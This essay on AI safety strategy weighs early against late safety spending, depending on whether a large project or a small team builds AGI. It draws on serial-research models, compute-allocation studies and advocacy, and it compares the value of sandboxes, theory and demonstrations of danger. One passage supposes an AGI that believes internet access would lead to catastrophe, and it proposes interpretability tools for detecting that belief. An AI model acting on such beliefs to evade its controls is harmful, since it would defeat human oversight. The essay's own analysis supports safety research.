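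The small-team case resembles Cotton-Barratt's "soon" case because less safety work will have been done when AGI arrives. If a small team has a 10% chance of building AGI, the ratio of probabilities is 1/9 and the ratio of resources is 4, which multiply to 0.44. The small-team case would then get priority only if relevance favoured it by a factor of more than 2.25. Relevance did favour the "soon" case in Cotton-Barratt's comparison, since AI that comes soon will probably look like the AI people already know. But if the small team uses a new paradigm, relevance favours the other case, because researchers can study today's large models directly but can only guess at the small team's design.

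He also noticed a reason why people might neglect unlikely cases more than they should. Preparing for something with a 1% chance of happening will look foolish afterwards 99 times out of 100, and it is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on such work. The same probably applies to preparing for an unknown team with an unknown method, so a field that avoided looking foolish would do too little of it.

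### Research that late money cannot buy

We have assumed so far that late spending on safety can replace early spending. The main reason to doubt this is that alignment research may offer few problems that people can usefully work on at once, in which case a project with billions of dollars and three years of warning couldn't do much with either.

Yudkowsky has argued that safe AI depends more on mathematics and insight, while people can cobble together an unsafe AI from many pieces. If so, extra people would speed up unsafe AI more than safety research. *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research* collects this argument along with an interview in which Christiano appears to reject it. Nobody seems to have measured λ for alignment research, and the estimates for other fields vary too much to settle the question.

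In a simple model from *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares of MIRI supposes that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces, which 180 people could finish in parallel. The remaining 100 form four chains that take 25 years each, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish. Bringing AGI forward by two years would be fatal, even if doing so got the other 900 person-years done.

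In Soares's model, the reason to start the 25-year work now is almost the same whether a large project or a small team builds AGI. Earlier researchers must already have finished 22 years of each chain if the large project has three years of warning, and 24 and a half if the small team has six months. The 900 person-years of divisible work are different in principle, but three years is too short even for a five-year piece, so a large project would have to start that work early as well.

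Several readers questioned the assumption that the chains are long. One pointed out that Soares's examples of serial work came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering goes much faster when people spend more on it, as in wartime. Another thought safety methods might not need a complete theory. Practical methods could be good enough for AI at about the human level, which could then help find methods for the next generation. If that is right, a large project could do a great deal in three years, and early work would matter less to it. This would strengthen the argument for singling out the small-team case, because only the large project could afford this kind of late work.

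*Manhattan project for aligned AI* describes a late crash programme with tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and dozens of the best AI scientists. The author doubts that 40 such people could solve alignment within a few years, starting from what is known now. They would not agree on what the problem was, and many of the best scientists would see no reason to join. The author therefore wants earlier research to make the danger clear enough for leading scientists to take it seriously, and to narrow the possible approaches until a large staff can develop one of them.

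On this view, early ideas make late money useful, so the calculation is wrong to add the two together. The $3 billion might be worth a great deal with the right early work and almost nothing without it. An extra dollar spent early could then be worth more in the large-project case than in the small-team case, where there is no late money to make useful. Cook and Corlouer's result about the fire alarm also suggests this.

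The atomic bomb supports this only in part. One commenter on the essay says that by 1942 the simplest route to a bomb had two important unknowns: the amount of uranium-235 it needed and how fast a factory could separate that from ordinary uranium. Dividing the amount by the rate gave the time required. Early estimates of the amount varied by a factor of ten, so the time could have been anywhere from one year to ten. The same commenter argues that the project could have finished about a year sooner with a better type of centrifuge, which needed a clever design but no advanced materials. If so, even spending 0.4% of GDP did not produce the idea in time, and a few people working on centrifuges in the 1930s might have shortened the project more than many thousands of extra workers did later. Alignment has more unknowns than the bomb had, and nobody yet knows which quantities would give a similar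 estimate of the time required.

Early safety knowledge is also valuable in recent economic models of a single large laboratory. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an 18-month period that starts when AI can do all software engineering and ends when it surpasses the best human experts at nearly everything. If the laboratory behaves as usual, the chance of a catastrophe in that period is 75%, a figure based on the judgement of forecasters at the AI Futures Project and not on data. If the laboratory moves computing power from its customers to safety work near the beginning, the chance falls to 51%. Early safety work is more effective in the model because the knowledge it produces protects against all the danger still to come.

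Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what it would take to keep the monthly risk below a fixed limit without finishing more than a year late. The danger from the final system must fall by a factor of about 57, or 5.8 halvings. At the productivity the model assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months even with all of the laboratory's computing power. The laboratory therefore needs at least 17.2 months of full-time safety research, out of the 30 months it has for all its work. If earlier researchers had already achieved one halving that still applied, a company with an enormous data centre would save almost three months, so early work has a large benefit in the large-project case.

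Gan also finds that safety research can be worth postponing within this period if later research is more productive and early knowledge loses its value. This is the nearsightedness Ord describes, on a scale of months. Gan's figures depend heavily on the productivity of safety research, which is unknown. If productivity were less than 57% of the assumed value, no policy could keep both promises.

A large project might also use AI systems to do safety research, which would let it turn money into late safety work much faster. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* scores ten research areas on seven factors and concludes that automation will speed up capabilities first, mainly because improvements in capability are easier to recognize than improvements in safety. Automated researchers would still add to the large project's late safety work, but if they also shortened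 the warning time, the project might end up with less of it overall.

### Work that doesn't fit, or does harm

The most obvious objection to preparing for a small team is that nobody knows what the team will build. The adoption figure of 6% already includes a 30% chance that the existing work applies to the team's design. But that figure is based on the work applying either fully or not at all, and partial fit has a different effect.

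If a team could use a tenth of all early work, both the existing stock and any addition to it would shrink to a tenth. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar would then be worth as much as if the team could use all the work. This no longer holds once the usable amount falls below the range in which success is possible. A tenth of $1 billion is $100 million, the bottom of that range in the earlier example. If the team could use only 6%, it would have $60 million of useful work, and a little more would not help at all. People who expect a poor fit should therefore prefer work that would fit almost any design to a larger amount of work that might fit slightly.

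Early safety work can also speed up AGI. Researchers sometimes defend such work by saying that it advances alignment more than capabilities. Soares replies that this isn't enough, because bringing AGI closer leaves fewer years for the long chains of research. The loss can be large even without any long chains. If the world spends roughly $600 million a year on safety, bringing AGI a month closer loses $50 million worth of that work. A $10 million safety project would then do more harm than good if it brought AGI closer by more than about six days, assuming its work is no better than average.

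This danger is probably greater for work aimed at the small-team case. Thousands of people are already trying to improve LLMs, so one more useful paper will rarely save them a week. A safety researcher who works out how the cortex learns might supply the idea a small team was missing. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* also finds that committing to a fixed share of safety research before anyone knows how well it works has little downside, unless the research advances capabilities too.

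Not everyone agrees that such side effects are important. One reader of Soares's essay argued that only larger models and better pursuit of goals bring AGI closer, and that studying how a model works inside does not. Another thought a key variable was the time between understanding roughly how to build AGI and having a superintelligence, and guessed that each doubling of that time would be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future. This reader thought that keeping actual systems close to the best that current knowledge allows might lengthen that time. The argument has some force for LLMs, which people can watch improving, but less for a paradigm that nobody uses until it is nearly finished.

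### Influence over builders who can be named

Early money can fund advocacy as well as research. Suppose a $10 million campaign could persuade the large project to raise its safety share from 1% to 1.1%, which would add $300 million of late safety work over three years. If the campaign were certain to succeed, it would be a better use of the money than early research, even with full adoption, unless the small-team case were at least 88% likely. If the campaign had a one-in-ten chance of success, that threshold would be about 32%.

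These numbers are also invented, but the advantage they describe is real. A campaigner can find the head of a large AI company, a journalist can report what the company does, and a legislature can make it do more. They can't do this with a small team they don't know about. The best strategies for late work also need someone to carry them out. For example, Bostrom (2026) argues that, for many assumptions about risk and the value of delay, it would be best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, but he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A small team could also decide to pause, but outsiders who didn't know about it couldn't ask it to.

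Influence also has weaknesses. In Cook and Corlouer's model, it becomes more expensive as more people compete for it, and it loses value if someone else becomes more likely to build AGI than the developers being influenced. A small-team breakthrough is the extreme case. If a start-up with ten chips built AGI, earlier meetings with OpenAI or Google would have had no influence on it. Cook and Corlouer's best schedules split spending about evenly between research and influence, so the half spent on influencing known developers would be lost.

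This objection seems stronger than the one about fit, because it holds even if the early research is excellent. But there is still a reason to do some early research, because a company that agrees to spend another $300 million on safety needs to know what to spend it on.

### Early work that serves both cases

A funder doesn't always have to choose between the two cases, because some early work would help whoever built AGI.

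| Early work | If a large project builds AGI | If a small team builds AGI |
|---|---|---|
| General theory of how AI systems acquire and keep goals | Gives a crash programme somewhere to start | Helps if the theory covers the new design |
| Tests and sandboxes that work on any design | Saves time once the warning comes | May show the team what it has built |
| Clear demonstrations of danger | Help to recruit scientists and justify delay | Make the team more likely to take care |
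| Crisis plans and confidential ways to report | Shorten the argument about what to do | Give the team someone to tell |
| Methods for reading the internal workings of LLMs | Very useful if AGI is an LLM | Probably little use |
| Influence over the leading companies | Very useful | No use |

General theory is the work most likely to take many years of sequential steps, so a late start does the most damage there. Nearsightedness also harms it most, because the theory that seems most general today may turn out to describe only the systems researchers had in mind when they wrote it.

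Tests and sandboxes are a safer choice. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika recommend preparing tools and ideas for use in a crisis, and lowering the cost of safety features so that developers have less reason to leave them out. They point to the early Internet, whose designers paid little attention to security and left others to deal with the resulting problems ever since. They also cite a report for the US Department of Defense, which estimates that about 75% of the decisions that matter for safety come early in a system's development. That estimate supports early safety work less than it seems to, because work in the first months of a particular AGI project could still count as late, and a small team might have no safety researcher during those months.

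Demonstrations of danger could lengthen the warning time. A commenter on *Manhattan project for aligned AI* suggests building tools in advance that can find where an AGI stores its beliefs, learn to read them by looking for known facts, and then check whether the AGI believes a catastrophe would follow if it got internet access. If it does, governments might take that more seriously than abstract arguments, and might agree to controls that would give researchers 30 years instead of five. Such tools don't exist for an unknown design, and the team would have to let someone use them. But even a much cruder demonstration could help a team realise what it had, or help a large company's safety staff win an argument about delay.

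The extra value of work that helps in both cases depends on the same numbers as before. If a small team has a 10% chance of building AGI and would adopt the work half the time, such work is worth 22% more than work that is equally useful to a large project but useless to a small team. It is worth 44% more if the small team would always adopt it, and only about 3% more if the chance of adoption is 6%. A funder who accepts the 22% figure should still pay for a method that works only on LLMs if it would help a large project at least 25% more than a general method would. Work that helps only a small team would have to be more than 5.5 times as useful to that team as the general method to justify funding it instead.

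These odds apply to the next dollar, and the best choice changes as one area receives more money. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that uncertainty about when AI will transform the world matters even more for the whole portfolio of work than for any one person's plans. The same is true of uncertainty about who will build AGI. If nearly everyone studies LLMs, a few researchers who prepare for a different design can add more than one would expect from the averages, even if each of them doubts that anyone will need their work.
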